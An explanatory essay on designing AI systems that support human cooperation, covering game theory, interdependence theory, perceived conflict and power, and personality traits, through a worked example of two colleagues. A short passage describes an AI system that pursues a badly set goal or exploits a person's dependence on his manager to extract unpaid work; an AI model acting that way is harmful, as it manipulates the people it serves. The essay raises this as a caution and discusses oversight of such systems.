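# Designing AI systems that help people cooperate: what to model about people and how to act on it

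## The task: an AI system that helps people work together

Hybrid intelligence is a branch of artificial intelligence research on systems that work alongside people and extend what people can do, instead of doing their work for them. *A Research Agenda for Hybrid Intelligence* (Akata, Balliet and colleagues, 2020) calls for systems that collaborate with people, adapt to them, behave responsibly and can explain their actions. According to VU Amsterdam, the Hybrid Intelligence Centre has divided its research along the same four lines.

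Akata and colleagues' agenda is mostly about what machines must be able to do, but a short passage on collaboration discusses how people see each other. It begins with the accepted explanations of human cooperation: kinship, helping people who have helped you, helping people known for helping others, and learning the norms of one's group. They add that people quickly judge a social situation by how much they depend on one another, who holds power and how far their interests conflict, and that this judgment can affect their willingness to cooperate. They conclude that an AI system should be "aware of these traits in humans" and use that knowledge to act in ways that favour collaboration.

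"Traits" here loosely covers both judgements of a situation and lasting dispositions. A person might judge that one colleague needs their help or that another could harm them. Dispositions include a habit of returning favours or a general concern for how others fare. A single fact may correct a mistaken judgement, but a disposition isn't a belief that could be mistaken, so a system can at best allow for it. A designer who confuses the two will build a system that explains facts to people who already understand them, or treats people as uncooperative when they have only misread the situation.

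Akata and colleagues did not propose a method either. Their five research questions on collaboration concern negotiation and delegation, common ground, complementary skills, messages that combine speech with gesture and other signals, and a computational "theory of mind", a model of what other people believe and want. The last comes nearest, but none of the five concerns how to find out whether a person sees a conflict where there is none, or what to do next if they do. This is no great fault in a research agenda, which is meant to list unsolved problems, but it leaves nearly all of the design work undone.

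### Cooperation and three games

*Behavioural Sociology of Humans and Machines* (Yasseri, Cui and Mutzner, 2026) defines cooperation behaviourally, as any action that supports a joint outcome, whether by contributing something that benefits others or by coordinating towards a shared goal. This definition doesn't depend on motives, which makes it convenient when some of the participants are machines. A cooperation problem is narrower. *Open Problems in Cooperative AI* (Dafoe, Hughes and colleagues, 2020) defines it as a situation in which agents could improve their joint welfare but cannot easily do so. Three simple games show different obstacles that can prevent them.

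In the Prisoner's Dilemma, two people each decide whether to cooperate without knowing the other's choice. In the New World Encyclopedia's *Prisoner's dilemma*, each gets 3 if both cooperate and 1 if neither does. If only one cooperates, that person gets 0 and the other gets 5. Refusing is better for each person whatever the other does, because it brings 5 instead of 3 if the other cooperates and 1 instead of 0 if the other refuses. But if both people follow this reasoning, they get 1 each when they could have had 3. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Prisoner’s Dilemma* (1997), any payoffs in the same order produce the same dilemma.

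The Stag Hunt takes its name from a passage in Rousseau. Two hunters can catch a stag together, or either can hunt a hare alone. In *The Stag Hunt*, Skyrms (2001) gives each hunter 4 if both hunt the stag. A hare hunter gets 3 whatever the other does, and a lone stag hunter gets 0. Here the best choice depends on what each hunter expects the other to do. If *p* is the probability that the other will hunt the stag, hunting the stag yields 4*p* on average and hunting a hare yields 3, so the stag is worth hunting only when *p* is at least 0.75. A hunter who thinks the other is equally likely to hunt the stag or not is therefore rational to choose the hare. Skyrms argues that rational players can reach the better outcome, but need a measure of trust to do so.

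| Outcome | Prisoner's Dilemma: own payoff | Stag Hunt: own payoff |
|---|---|---|
| Both contribute | 3 | 4 |
| Only the other contributes | 5 | 3 |
| Neither contributes | 1 | 3 |
| Only oneself contributes | 0 | 0 |

Trust gets harder to establish as the group grows. David Hume remarked that two neighbours can agree to drain a meadow but a thousand cannot, and Skyrms reads this as a Stag Hunt with many players. The problem appears in much smaller groups too. In a team of four where the work fails unless everybody contributes, a member who thinks each of the other three is 90 per cent reliable should put the chance that all three contribute at about 73 per cent, which is below the threshold.

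The public goods game is the usual way to extend the Prisoner's Dilemma to a group. Four people receive 20 units each and decide how many to put into a common pot. The experimenter multiplies the pot by 1.6 and divides it equally among all four, regardless of who contributed. If everybody gives everything, each ends with 32, and if nobody gives anything, each keeps 20. If one person gives nothing while the other three give everything, that person ends with 44 and the others with 24. Each person has an incentive to give nothing because each unit contributed returns only 0.4 to the giver, though it brings 1.6 to the group. The study *Towards a Biopsychological Understanding of Costly Punishment* used these values with 182 men at a German university. Milinski (2026), in *Economic Games*, reports that in many experiments people cooperate at first and free riding takes over after several rounds.

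For a designer, these games differ mainly in what would help people cooperate. In a Stag Hunt, it may be enough to give each person good reason to expect the other to contribute. In a single round of the Prisoner's Dilemma or the public goods game, people who care only about their own payoff do best by holding back even when they are certain that everyone else will contribute, so this assurance doesn't help and something about the situation has to change.

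### Two colleagues and a document

Ruth and Omar are colleagues whose manager wants them to write a joint funding proposal in a shared document. Each has a free afternoon to spend on either the proposal or their own work. If both work on the proposal, it will be good and each gains 4. Anyone who does their own work gains 3, whatever the other does. Anyone who works on the proposal alone gains 0, because half a proposal is worth nothing. These payoffs make the situation a Stag Hunt.

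Ruth sees it that way. Omar believes that a colleague can let the other person do all the writing and still get half the credit and a free afternoon, so he thinks the payoffs are those of the Prisoner's Dilemma.

Suppose an AI system tells Omar, truthfully, that Ruth intends to spend the afternoon on the proposal. If he had understood the facts and only doubted her, the news might raise his estimate of the chance that she will contribute above 75 per cent, and he would join in. But as he reads the situation, the news makes holding back more attractive, because holding back gains him 2 if Ruth contributes (5 instead of 3) and only 1 if she stays away (1 instead of 0). The same true message makes contributing more attractive to a person who sees a Stag Hunt and less attractive to one who sees a Prisoner's Dilemma. Omar instead needs to know that half a proposal will earn nobody any credit.

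Omar's mistake can also change what Ruth does. If she suspects how he sees things, she will expect him to stay out, and her best reply is then to stay out too. Each gets 3 when they could have had 4. Worse, Omar sees that Ruth did not contribute, as he would have predicted, so the outcome gives him no reason to reconsider.

Players in a laboratory game are shown the payoffs, but people at work have to infer how their interests are connected. A project summary in CORDIS, the European Union's database of research projects, gives this as one reason why cooperation in the field can differ from cooperation in the laboratory. People make this inference by judging dependence, conflict and power, which psychology studies. The system also has to infer how their interests are connected, and it can be wrong too. If the proposal really were a Prisoner's Dilemma, Omar's caution would be sound, and a system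 that talked him out of it would expose him to the payoff of 0.

Omar might also be right about a single afternoon's work but wrong about a year of it. Skyrms shows that a seeming Prisoner's Dilemma can turn out to be a Stag Hunt when the same people expect to meet again. Suppose that after every joint task there is a 60 per cent chance of another, which makes two and a half tasks on average. Each person has only two strategies: never contribute, or contribute until the other fails to and then never again. With the Prisoner's Dilemma payoffs above, two people who follow the second strategy earn 3 a task, or 7.5 in all. Someone who never contributes gets 5 from such a partner once and 1 a task afterwards, or 6.5 in all. Two people who never contribute get 2.5 each, and a contributor who meets one of them gets 1.5. Each person therefore does best by matching the other's strategy, as in the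 Stag Hunt. With these payoffs, if the chance of another task falls below 50 per cent, the game is a Prisoner's Dilemma again. So a designer cannot tell which game two colleagues are in without some idea of how long they expect to keep working together.

### Partner, planner and mediator

An AI system can enter such a situation in three ways. As a partner, it takes part itself. Dafoe and colleagues describe a car in heavy traffic that needs to cross several lanes, and another that could make room. A self-driving car that makes room is a partner, since it gives something up and the other driver's response affects its own passengers. *Bounded Normative Equivalence in Human–AI Cooperation* (Mutzner, Yasseri and Rauhut, 2026) reports an online experiment with 236 participants in which a program played a public goods game with three people. Depending on the group, the program contributed everything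 every round, contributed nothing, or matched the group's previous average. A partner can influence others only through its own conduct, but that influence can be considerable. If an AI co-author drafted enough of the proposal that a lone human contributor received 2 instead of 0, contributing would be worthwhile for Ruth once she thought Omar was 50 per cent likely to join in, instead of 75 per cent.

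A planner changes a group's rules or the connections between its members. Dafoe and colleagues distinguish an individual's perspective on a cooperation problem from that of a social planner, who considers the welfare of a whole population. Their everyday example is a navigation app that might spread drivers across the roads so that they do better than if each chose a route alone. This is difficult because every driver must still have a reason to follow the app. In Ruth and Omar's office, a planner might record who wrote each page so that nobody could take credit for a colleague's work, or pair Omar with someone he already trusts.

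A mediator helps people talk to each other. The simplest example is translation software for two people with no common language. It takes no share in what they agree on and doesn't change their payoffs, but without it they might not reach any agreement. For Ruth and Omar, a mediator could ask each of them what they plan to do and what they think happens to a half-written proposal, then pass on the answers with their permission.

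Game theorists use "mediator" in a different sense. In *CoopEval* (2026), a set of tests of language models in social dilemmas, a mediator makes the move for any player who delegates it. A mediator that cooperates when both players delegate, and defects when only one does, removes the temptation to defect in the Prisoner's Dilemma, because a player who doesn't delegate when the other does gets at most 1 instead of 3. But this kind of mediator chooses for the players, whereas a mediator in the everyday sense informs their choices.

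Whether the system acts for people or helps them act has consequences that outlast the task. Yasseri and colleagues discuss an experiment, published by Shirado and others in 2023, in which pairs of people remotely drove robotic vehicles in a repeated coordination task, some with automatic steering assistance. The assistance reduced the give-and-take between the two drivers, and the effect persisted after the experimenters switched the assistance off. Steering differs greatly from writing proposals, but the warning also applies to the AI co-author. If it drafts so much that neither colleague needs the other, they finish the document without a chance to learn whether they can rely on each other.

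### Whose goal it is

AI alignment usually means getting a machine to pursue what its user intends. Dafoe and colleagues call this a "vertical" problem, with one human principal and one machine, and distinguish it from the "horizontal" problems of cooperation, in which the preferences of several parties all count. The proposal by Akata and colleagues involves both kinds of problem. The system they describe has a goal for how people behave, and the person who chose that goal need not be Ruth or Omar.

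A well-meant goal can do harm if it is badly worded. Suppose the manager sets the system to increase contributions to shared documents. If neither colleague is contributing, persuading Ruth alone counts as progress, but it takes her gain from 3 to 0, leaves Omar's at 3 and so halves their joint gain. Or suppose the system's encouragement leads each of them to contribute half the time, independently of the other. They then gain 2.5 each on average, less than the 3 they would have had if the system had left them alone. The encouragement benefits them only if each comes to contribute more than three-quarters of the time. In the public goods game, by contrast, every extra unit contributed raises the group's total, though the giver ends up with less. The system therefore has to work out which situation it is in before it can tell whether a count of contributions is a fair measure of the group's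 welfare or a harmful target.

Letting the system learn the goal from what people do does not solve the problem. Bertino, Doshi-Velez and colleagues (2020), in *Artificial Intelligence & Cooperation*, point out that a system that passively observes behaviour will learn that a person eats candy bars but miss their considered wish to go to the gym. Omar's case is subtler because it doesn't involve weakness of will. He spends his afternoons on his own work because he is mistaken about the payoffs, and a system that took this for a preference would arrange for him to work alone.

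The goal may also not be well meant. Bertino and colleagues observe that a machine needs to predict people in order to cooperate with them, and that this ability works equally well for steering them towards decisions that unfairly favour one party. A system that knows Omar feels dependent on his manager could use that to get him to work unpaid evenings, and the document would show a rise in cooperation. Such influence becomes manipulation when it works through deception or through weaknesses in a person's judgement, and where that line falls is a separate ethical question. Cooperation can also harm people outside it. Dafoe and colleagues list exclusion and collusion among the dangers of their own programme, and two colleagues may cooperate to keep a third off the proposal.

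So it matters who authorised the system, whose interests it serves and who can challenge what it does. Yasseri and colleagues would ask these questions of any such arrangement. They imagine an AI system that recommends how to divide work among staff. In one office, staff can object to its proposals, and none takes effect until a manager approves it. In another, its proposals take effect unless somebody makes a case against them. The software is the same in both offices, but in the second, Omar has to argue against a goal that somebody else set for him or else accept it.

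## How people judge dependence, power and conflict

Omar mistook a Stag Hunt for a Prisoner's Dilemma. To notice such a mistake, a system needs a way to describe situations that nobody has written down as a game, and it needs to know which features of a situation people attend to. Interdependence theory, which the social psychologists Harold Kelley and John Thibaut set out in 1978, provides a way to describe situations. Whether people judge situations in the theory's terms is a separate empirical question, and until 2018 psychologists had no questionnaire that covered all the theory's dimensions at once.

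### Splitting a payoff into parts

Kelley and Thibaut began with two people who have two options each. Across the four possible outcomes, one person's payoff varies with what that person does, what the other does, and how the two choices combine. Each effect is a difference between two average payoffs.

In the Prisoner's Dilemma, a person who contributes gets 3 or 0, an average of 1.5, and a person who holds back gets 5 or 1, an average of 3. Contributing therefore lowers a person's own payoff by 1.5 on average. A person gets 3 or 5 when the other contributes, an average of 4, and 0 or 1 when the other holds back, an average of 0.5, so the other's contribution raises the average payoff by 3.5. Matching choices bring 3 or 1, an average of 2, and differing choices bring 5 or 0, an average of 2.5, so matching lowers the average payoff by 0.5. In the Stag Hunt, by the same calculation, contributing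 lowers a person's average payoff by 1, the other's contribution raises it by 2, and matching raises it by 2.

| | Prisoner's Dilemma | Stag Hunt |
|---|---|---|
| Effect of own contribution (*a*) | −1.5 | −1 |
| Effect of the other's contribution (*b*) | +3.5 | +2 |
| Effect of matching choices (*c*) | −0.5 | +2 |
| Mutual dependence | 0.85 | 0.89 |
| Correlation between the two payoffs | −0.69 | 0 |
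| Difference in power | 0 | 0 |

Mutual dependence is the share of the variation in a person's payoff that the other person influences, or (*b*² + *c*²) / (*a*² + *b*² + *c*²). The measure of conflict is the correlation between the two people's payoffs over the four outcomes. It runs from −1, where one person's gain is always the other's loss, to +1, where they always gain and lose together. For two people in identical positions, it equals (2*ab* + *c*²) / (*a*² + *b*² + *c*²). In the Prisoner's Dilemma this is −10.25/14.75, or about −0.69. In the Stag Hunt the numerator is −4 + 4, so the correlation is 0.

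The two games differ in how much the players' interests conflict. The players depend on each other to nearly the same degree in both, and neither game gives one player more power. Even the Stag Hunt has some conflict, because contributing lowers the contributor's own payoff by 1 on average while helping the other player, but the gain from matching choices exactly offsets that conflict. That gain also makes the Stag Hunt a coordination problem, in which the value of one person's choice depends on the other's. Kelley and Thibaut treated coordination as a fourth dimension.

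These averages assume that the other person is equally likely to contribute or not. As the other person becomes more likely to contribute, the loss from contributing in the Stag Hunt shrinks and eventually becomes a gain, while the loss in the Prisoner's Dilemma grows.

One person has power over another when their dependence on each other is unequal. Suppose Omar's effort changes both his own payoff and his manager's by 1, and the manager's decision changes both by 3. Omar's dependence is then 9/10 and the manager's is 1/10, and the difference, 0.8, measures the manager's power over him. This difference is the same whether or not their interests conflict. Their payoffs correlate at +1 if each prefers the choice that helps the other, and at −1 if each prefers the choice that harms the other. Omar has little to fear from the manager in the first case and a great deal in the second, although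 the manager's power is 0.8 in both.

### Why people might have a sense of this

Outside the laboratory, people aren't given these numbers. Columbus and Molho (2021), in *Subjective Interdependence and Prosocial Behaviour*, describe an evolutionary explanation of how people manage without them. According to functional interdependence theory, the same patterns of interdependence recurred throughout human evolution, and people came to think about situations in terms of dependence, conflict and power. Gerpott, Balliet and colleagues (2018), in *How Do People Think About Interdependence?*, mention that this could help people predict what others will do, influence them, choose a suitable partner for the task at hand and leave bad situations in time.

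Syme and Balliet (2024), in *Psychological Adaptations for Fitness Interdependence Underlie Cooperation Across Human Ecologies*, explain why humans in particular might have needed the ability to infer interdependence. Great ape mothers feed their young alone, but human mothers rely on a network of helpers, and human foragers hunt together, pool food against shortages and maintain alliances with other groups. By one estimate Syme and Balliet cite, a hunter-gatherer man interacts with about 300 other men, while a male chimpanzee interacts with about 21 other males. More partners and more shared tasks bring more kinds of interdependence. In a mathematical model they cite, natural selection can favour the ability to infer interdependence only if interdependence varies enough for the benefits of inferring it to outweigh the effort.

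The evolutionary explanation is plausible, but people could also learn these distinctions within a lifetime, so a designer need not rely on it. It also fits the evidence imperfectly, because Syme and Balliet include coordination among the dimensions that people evolved to infer, and it is the one dimension that researchers have failed to find in people's descriptions of situations.

### A questionnaire for situations

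Gerpott and colleagues found that failure when they set out to test six dimensions, the original four and two that Kelley and others added in 2003. The added dimensions are how far a situation affects later dealings between the same people, and how well each person knows what the other wants. Gerpott and colleagues wrote 242 statements, and ten specialists helped them cut the list to 72. In a series of online studies with about 300 Americans each, participants described a recent situation involving another person and rated how well each statement fitted it.

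Five of the six dimensions emerged, but coordination did not. People who agreed with statements that coordination mattered tended to agree with statements that it didn't, and even the specialists had trouble classifying these statements. Power nearly failed in the same way because participants struggled with statements that compared how strongly each person affected the other. Their answers became consistent when the researchers instead asked who had more or less control, on a scale from "definitely the other" to "definitely myself". A system that needs to measure power should also ask directly who has more control.

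The result is the Situational Interdependence Scale, which has 30 items, six for each dimension, and a short version with ten.

| Dimension | Sample item |
|---|---|
| Mutual dependence | "What each of us does in this situation affects the other." |
| Conflict of interests | "Our preferred outcomes in this situation are conflicting." |
| Relative power | "Who has the most impact on what happens in this situation?" |
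| Future interdependence | "How we behave now will have consequences for future outcomes." |
| Information certainty | "We both know what the other wants." |

The five-part structure is approximate. Gerpott and colleagues accepted values of 0.80 or higher on a common index of fit, where 1 is perfect, but four of their seven sets of answers fell below that. Mutual and future dependence were also hard to separate in everyday situations, since people who need each other today usually meet again. Columbus and Molho later dropped the two added dimensions, arguing that they concern uncertainty about information and future dealings. This leaves dependence, conflict and power, the three that Akata and colleagues mention.

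To find out whether these judgements predict behaviour, Gerpott and colleagues randomly assigned 280 Americans to one of two games with lottery tickets. In a version of the Prisoner's Dilemma, each player had 100 tickets and could give any number to the other, who received twice that number. In a dictator game, only one player had tickets to give, so the other depended entirely on that player. Afterwards, participants described the game using the scale and a rival questionnaire, DIAMONDS, which covers eight broader features of situations, such as duty, adversity and deception. DIAMONDS explained 11 per cent of the variance in how many tickets people gave. Adding the five interdependence dimensions explained another 24 per cent, nearly all of it through perceived conflict.

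The 24 per cent comes from this single experiment, and participants rated the game after choosing. Someone who has just kept all the tickets has a motive to describe the players' interests as opposed. Still, the game people played explained only 9 per cent of the variance in giving, while their perceptions of it explained 32 per cent. Two people in the same game could see it differently, as Ruth and Omar do.

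### Fourteen thousand everyday situations

A designer can learn little from laboratory games about how often people at home or at work believe their interests conflict. Columbus, Molho and colleagues (2020), in *Interdependence and Cooperation in Daily Life*, recruited 139 couples and a separate sample of 284 individuals in the Netherlands. For a week, participants received seven messages a day at random times, each with a link to a short survey about their most recent situation. Couples reported 6,766 situations with each other, and the individuals reported 7,248 situations that could involve anyone. Participants rated dependence, conflict and power with two items each. They also rated how harmful or beneficial each person's behaviour had been to the other.

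Participants saw most of daily life as harmonious. They rated conflict above the midpoint of the scale in only 7 per cent of situations with a romantic partner and 9 per cent of situations with people in general. They reported exactly equal power in 78 and 69 per cent respectively, and said they had left the other person worse off in about 5 per cent. They also played a Stag Hunt and a Prisoner's Dilemma in the laboratory and rated both. The most common everyday situation had almost the same ratings as the Stag Hunt.

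If that is right, many people who fail to cooperate may have enough goodwill but lack assurance about each other. Columbus and colleagues suggest that making intentions common knowledge may do more than trying to make people care about others. But participants rated situations as they saw them, and some may have seen a Prisoner's Dilemma as a matter of common interest because they liked the other person or expected to meet again. About nine in ten participants were born in the Netherlands, where dependable laws and norms may help align people's interests, and nobody knows whether the pattern holds in very different societies. The study also covers friends and family much better than offices, since supervisors figured in only 2 per cent of the individuals' situations and colleagues in 15 per cent.

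The kind of relationship explained only about 1 per cent of the variance in each dimension. People did report less power with supervisors than with anyone else, and more conflict with strangers than with partners, family or friends. Ratings also varied more between situations than between people, although some of the variation between situations is measurement error. An organisation chart is therefore a poor substitute for asking about the current task, and a rating from last month's task may not help much with this one.

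Perceived conflict had by far the strongest link with cooperation. Among the individuals, their own cooperation fell by 0.28 standard deviations for each one-standard-deviation rise in perceived conflict, and rose by 0.09 for the same rise in mutual dependence. Relative power was not linked to cooperation on average.

In those comparisons, the same person rated the situation and reported the behaviour, so a bad mood could have made both answers more negative. With the couples, the researchers could avoid this problem by comparing one partner's rating of the situation with the other partner's report of how the first had behaved. Conflict still predicted less cooperation, but the effect was smaller, at 0.13. Dependence no longer had a clear effect, and power again had none. Designers should start from this smaller figure when estimating how well one person's answers predict the behaviour that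 others will see.

Cooperation fell more steeply with conflict for whichever person had more power. Among individuals with high relative power, their own cooperation fell by 0.35 for each standard deviation of conflict, compared with 0.24 among those with low power. Participants also reported a larger fall in the other person's cooperation when that person had more power (0.37) than when the participant did (0.25). The fall was larger when mutual dependence was high (0.32) than when it was low (0.23), and largest when power and dependence were both high. All the interactions together explained only about 1 per cent of additional variance among the individuals and 0.4 per cent among the couples, where the improvement was too small to be statistically reliable.

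### Whether perceived conflict changes behaviour

Participants in the daily-life study rated each situation after it had ended. Someone who has just quarrelled may conclude that interests were opposed all along, in which case the failure to cooperate caused the perception of conflict. The laboratory games avoid part of this problem, because participants rated them before learning what the other player had done. In the Prisoner's Dilemma 56 per cent cooperated, compared with 82 per cent in the Stag Hunt, and differences in perceived conflict statistically accounted for 44 per cent of that gap.

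A stronger test is to keep the payoffs the same and change how people see them. Experimenters have long done this by giving the Prisoner's Dilemma different names. *Playing a different game* (Columbus, Münich and Gerpott, 2020) reports two studies, with 1,615 participants in total, that described it as either a "community" game or a "stock exchange" game. When players had to choose between cooperating and not, the description changed how many cooperated. Perceived conflict statistically accounted for this effect, but players' beliefs about what others would do and their concern for others did not. The best evidence that perceived conflict is a cause comes from a further analysis, not planned in advance, in which the researchers changed perceived conflict independently of the name and cooperation changed with it.

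Under this explanation, people can act differently without changing their expectations of others or becoming more generous. Suppose Omar is 80 per cent sure that Ruth will work on the proposal. He does best to join her if he sees the situation as a Stag Hunt, and to stay away if he sees it as a Prisoner's Dilemma.

The effect is fragile, though. When Columbus, Münich and Gerpott let players choose how much to give instead of only whether to give, the names made no difference. Names may also affect cooperation by changing what players expect from each other. *Social framing effects* (Ellingsen, Johannesson and colleagues, 2012) found more cooperation in a "Community Game" than in a "Stock Market Game", but the difference vanished when only one of the two players controlled her own choice. If the name had changed how she saw the players' interests, it should still have affected her, so a change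 in expectations explains the result more easily. The two sets of experiments have not settled which explanation is right, so a system should estimate people's expectations of each other separately and not assume that a change in perceived conflict explains the whole effect.

A designer who says as little as possible still influences perceptions. *Spontaneous associations and label framing have similar effects in the public goods game* reports that players bring their own associations to a neutrally described game, and that these can affect contributions about as much as a label does. The actual payoffs matter too, so describing a bad arrangement in friendlier terms is no substitute for improving it. The most robust finding in the economist Simon Gächter's Prisoner's Dilemma experiments is that people cooperate more when the gain from mutual cooperation over mutual defection is larger. If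 both colleagues stood to gain 4 instead of 3 from a joint proposal, more people would probably contribute, even though they would still gain more by holding back.

### How accurate the judgements are

In a game with known payoffs, researchers can compare what people perceive with the facts. Participants in the daily-life study by Columbus and colleagues played four games: the Prisoner's Dilemma; the Stag Hunt; Chicken, in which each player wants the other to give way but both do badly if neither does; and Maximizing Difference, in which the only reason not to cooperate is to end up ahead of the other player. The payoffs differed from those above, so the correlations also differ a little.

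| Game | Correlation between payoffs | Perceived conflict (1 to 5) | Players who cooperated |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prisoner's Dilemma | −0.80 | 3.23 | 56% |
| Chicken | 0.20 | 3.20 | 79% |
| Stag Hunt | 0.20 | 2.25 | 82% |
| Maximizing Difference | 0.80 | 2.12 | 89% |

Players recognised that none of the games gave either side more power, and that the Prisoner's Dilemma contained more conflict than the Stag Hunt. But they saw nearly as much conflict in Chicken as in the Prisoner's Dilemma, although by the payoffs Chicken has no more conflict than the Stag Hunt. Columbus and colleagues suggest that people judge conflict more by signs that one player could exploit the other than by signs that the players might distrust each other. In Chicken and the Prisoner's Dilemma, a player can gain by refusing to cooperate when the other cooperates, whereas in the Stag Hunt the only danger is that the other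 won't turn up. Omar's mistake fits this pattern, since he worries that a colleague will get half the credit without doing any of the work.

Perceived conflict alone is not enough to predict how often people cooperate. In the table, people saw almost the same conflict in Chicken as in the Prisoner's Dilemma, but many more of them cooperated in Chicken, presumably because a player who doesn't cooperate there risks the worst outcome. A system given only their perceived conflict would have predicted similar cooperation rates in the two games.

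Everyday situations have no table of payoffs to check people's judgements against, so researchers have to rely on agreement between observers. When both partners in a couple rated the same situation, their ratings correlated at 0.30 for conflict, 0.27 for power and 0.15 for dependence. These correlations are modest for people who live together, though short questionnaires lower such correlations. If Ruth tells the system that her interests and Omar's coincide, it learns what she thinks but little about whether Omar would agree.

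Outsiders did better when they had a written account. Gerpott and colleagues asked 514 people to describe a situation in about ten sentences and had six trained raters judge it from the description alone. The raters' average judgements correlated with the participants' own at 0.61 for conflict, 0.59 for power and 0.56 for mutual dependence. These figures probably overstate the raters' accuracy, because the researchers had asked for situations that were clearly high or low on one dimension. They still suggest that an account in a person's own words contains usable information, which is relevant to attempts to recognise such judgements automatically.

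People also rely on cues that may mislead them. In another of Gerpott and colleagues' studies, 177 participants looked at a drawing of two people and took the point of view of one of them. They saw more conflict when the people in the drawing had their arms crossed, although people may also cross their arms because they are cold. Participants felt more powerful when they took the point of view of the person standing up. Columbus and Molho report that people also give too much weight to misleading features of a voice when they judge power.

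The best-known error occurs in negotiation. According to Columbus and Molho, inexperienced negotiators often begin by overestimating how far the parties' interests conflict. Suppose Ruth and Omar are dividing the work on the proposal. Ruth values writing the text at 4 and preparing the budget at 1, and Omar values them the other way round. If each assumes that the other wants the same task, they may split both tasks evenly and get 2.5 each, instead of the 4 each would get by taking the task they value more. Gerpott and colleagues cite earlier research in which negotiators who perceived more conflict conceded less and reached agreements that were worse for both sides.

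This error is a promising target for a system because people can correct it. Columbus and Molho report that negotiators learn how their interests fit together by asking questions or by experiencing outcomes over time. Experience did not help in the funding case, where Ruth's absence only confirmed what Omar already believed. Asking each of them which part they preferred could have settled the division in a minute.

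People can also underestimate conflict. Columbus and Molho describe a "self-interest illusion", in which conflict with a rival group makes people less aware that their interests differ from those of their own group. A team racing a competitor to a deadline may not notice that one member is doing all the weekend work. An AI system that tried to reduce perceived conflict wherever it found any would make that member's position worse.

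### What a system should estimate

The system should give priority to perceived conflict, because it has the strongest link with cooperation of the three judgements, both in everyday life and in the laboratory, and is the only one with experimental evidence of a causal effect. The system should estimate it for each person and each task, and keep that estimate separate from its own estimate of how people's interests actually fit together. If Omar sees more conflict than the facts support, information can help, but if he sees it accurately, something about the arrangement has to change. Lasting dispositions also influence these perceptions, and trust seems to weaken the effect of conflict, so the same rating can mean different things for different people.

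People can't reliably report on a questionnaire how much coordination a task requires, so the system should be able to work it out itself. It would have to ask about concrete consequences, such as what happens to the proposal if only one person works on it. Ruth and Omar answer that question differently, and their answers distinguish the Stag Hunt from the Prisoner's Dilemma better than any rating of required coordination.

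Mutual dependence has a small positive link with cooperation, but conflict also did more damage where dependence was high, so making people more dependent on each other may not always help. Giving two colleagues a joint deadline while they still believe that one of them will exploit the other could make matters worse. It would be safer to deal with the conflict first and tie their work together afterwards.

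A model that predicts cooperation by adding up separate effects of conflict, dependence and power would give power a weight of about zero, so a designer could leave power out by mistake. But power's effect depends on the level of conflict. In the figures for individuals, a person one standard deviation above average in power would cooperate roughly 0.1 standard deviations less than a person one standard deviation below average when conflict is high, and roughly 0.1 more when conflict is low. These differences cancel out unless the model includes a term that multiplies power by conflict.

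Including power improves prediction only slightly, which would hardly justify the trouble on its own. The better reason to include it is that power affects whom the system should approach. When interests conflict, the stronger person's cooperation is more likely to fail, while the weaker person may be easier to persuade and has more to lose. The weaker person's silence may also hide a conflict. Columbus and Molho describe a study of everyday norm violations in which people tended to confront offenders who had less power than they did, and to gossip about or avoid offenders who had more. If Omar and his manager disagree about unpaid evening work, Omar may well say nothing, and a system that records only open disputes would count them as cooperating.

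## Which lasting differences between people matter

A person's judgement of dependence, conflict and power can change with every task, but some differences between people last. Thielmann, Spadaro and Balliet (2020), in *Personality and Prosocial Behavior*, report that people's choices correlate at about 0.70 to 0.80 when they play the same economic game twice, and at about 0.40 between two different games. So a system can use someone's cooperation in one setting to help predict how they will act in another, though less accurately than if the same setting were repeated.

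Thielmann and colleagues combined 770 studies, covering 51 traits and six games, to find out which traits explain this consistency. They corrected the correlations for measurement error, so the correlations should be somewhat weaker for a system that relies on a short questionnaire. They left out coordination games, so their results apply less clearly to the Stag Hunt that Omar and Ruth actually face than to the Prisoner's Dilemma that Omar thinks he is in.

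### Concern for other people's payoffs

Social value orientation is the weight a person gives to their own and other people's payoffs when those payoffs depend on each other. Researchers measure it by asking people to divide money with a stranger. Suppose someone has to choose one of these options:

| Option | For oneself | For the other person | Orientation |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 85 | 85 | Prosocial |
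| B | 100 | 50 | Individualistic |
| C | 85 | 15 | Competitive |

A person who chooses A over B gives up 15 so that the other person gains 35. If they value each unit the other person receives at *w* units of their own, they will choose A when 35*w* is more than 15, which means *w* is above about 0.43. A competitive person also gives up 15, but does so to widen their lead from 50 to 70.

*Measuring Social Value Orientation* (Murphy, Ackermann and Handgraaf, 2011) introduced the Slider Measure, which offers a range of divisions in each question. *Social Value Orientation (SVO) Slider*, from the University of British Columbia's Sauder School of Business, gives a correlation of 0.915 between scores when people take the test twice. But according to *Wherefore art thou competitors*, many of the Slider's questions have no competitive option, and competitive people often answer as individualists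 do. The Triple Dominance Measure, which has three options per question like the table above, is a better choice for designers who need to tell competitive people from individualists.

Of the 51 traits, social value orientation had the strongest correlation with prosocial behaviour, at 0.26 across all six games and 0.28 in social dilemmas. Thielmann and colleagues warn that part of this correlation may come from how the trait is measured, since the test is itself a kind of economic game. *Social Value Orientation and Cooperation in Social Dilemmas* (Balliet, Parks and Joireman, 2009) found a correlation of 0.30 overall, but 0.23 when participants played for real money. Thielmann and colleagues found almost no difference between paid and unpaid games.

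A correlation of 0.28 is weak evidence about any one person. If both measures are normally distributed, someone with an above-average score has a 59 per cent chance of cooperating more than average, compared with 50 per cent if the two were unrelated.

### Honesty-Humility and general trust

Honesty-Humility, one of six broad traits in the HEXACO model of personality, is the tendency to treat others fairly even when one could exploit them without fear of retaliation. Researchers measure it with a questionnaire in which people rate statements about themselves. Scores correlated with prosocial behaviour at 0.20 overall and 0.18 in social dilemmas, but the correlation was higher when players had a chance to exploit someone. It was 0.26 in the dictator game and 0.02 among players who could only accept or reject another person's offer.

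General trust is a person's willingness to trust people in general, and questionnaires measure it too. It correlated at 0.15 with prosocial behavior, both across all games and in social dilemmas. It also correlated at 0.13 in the dictator game, where the other player has no move to make, so expecting others to cooperate is probably only part of why trust matters. Thielmann and colleagues suggest that people who care about others also expect more goodwill from them, so a trust questionnaire may partly measure generosity.

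Omar may distrust people in general and still trust a particular colleague, such as Ruth. In a study of everyday situations cited by Columbus and Molho, perceived conflict was less strongly linked to uncooperative behaviour when people trusted the person they were dealing with.

Self-control and conscientiousness, which a manager might look for in a team member, hardly predicted prosocial behaviour in these games. The correlation was 0.03 for self-control and almost exactly zero for conscientiousness. Both traits may still predict whether someone finishes their share of a proposal, which the games don't measure.

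### Conditional cooperation

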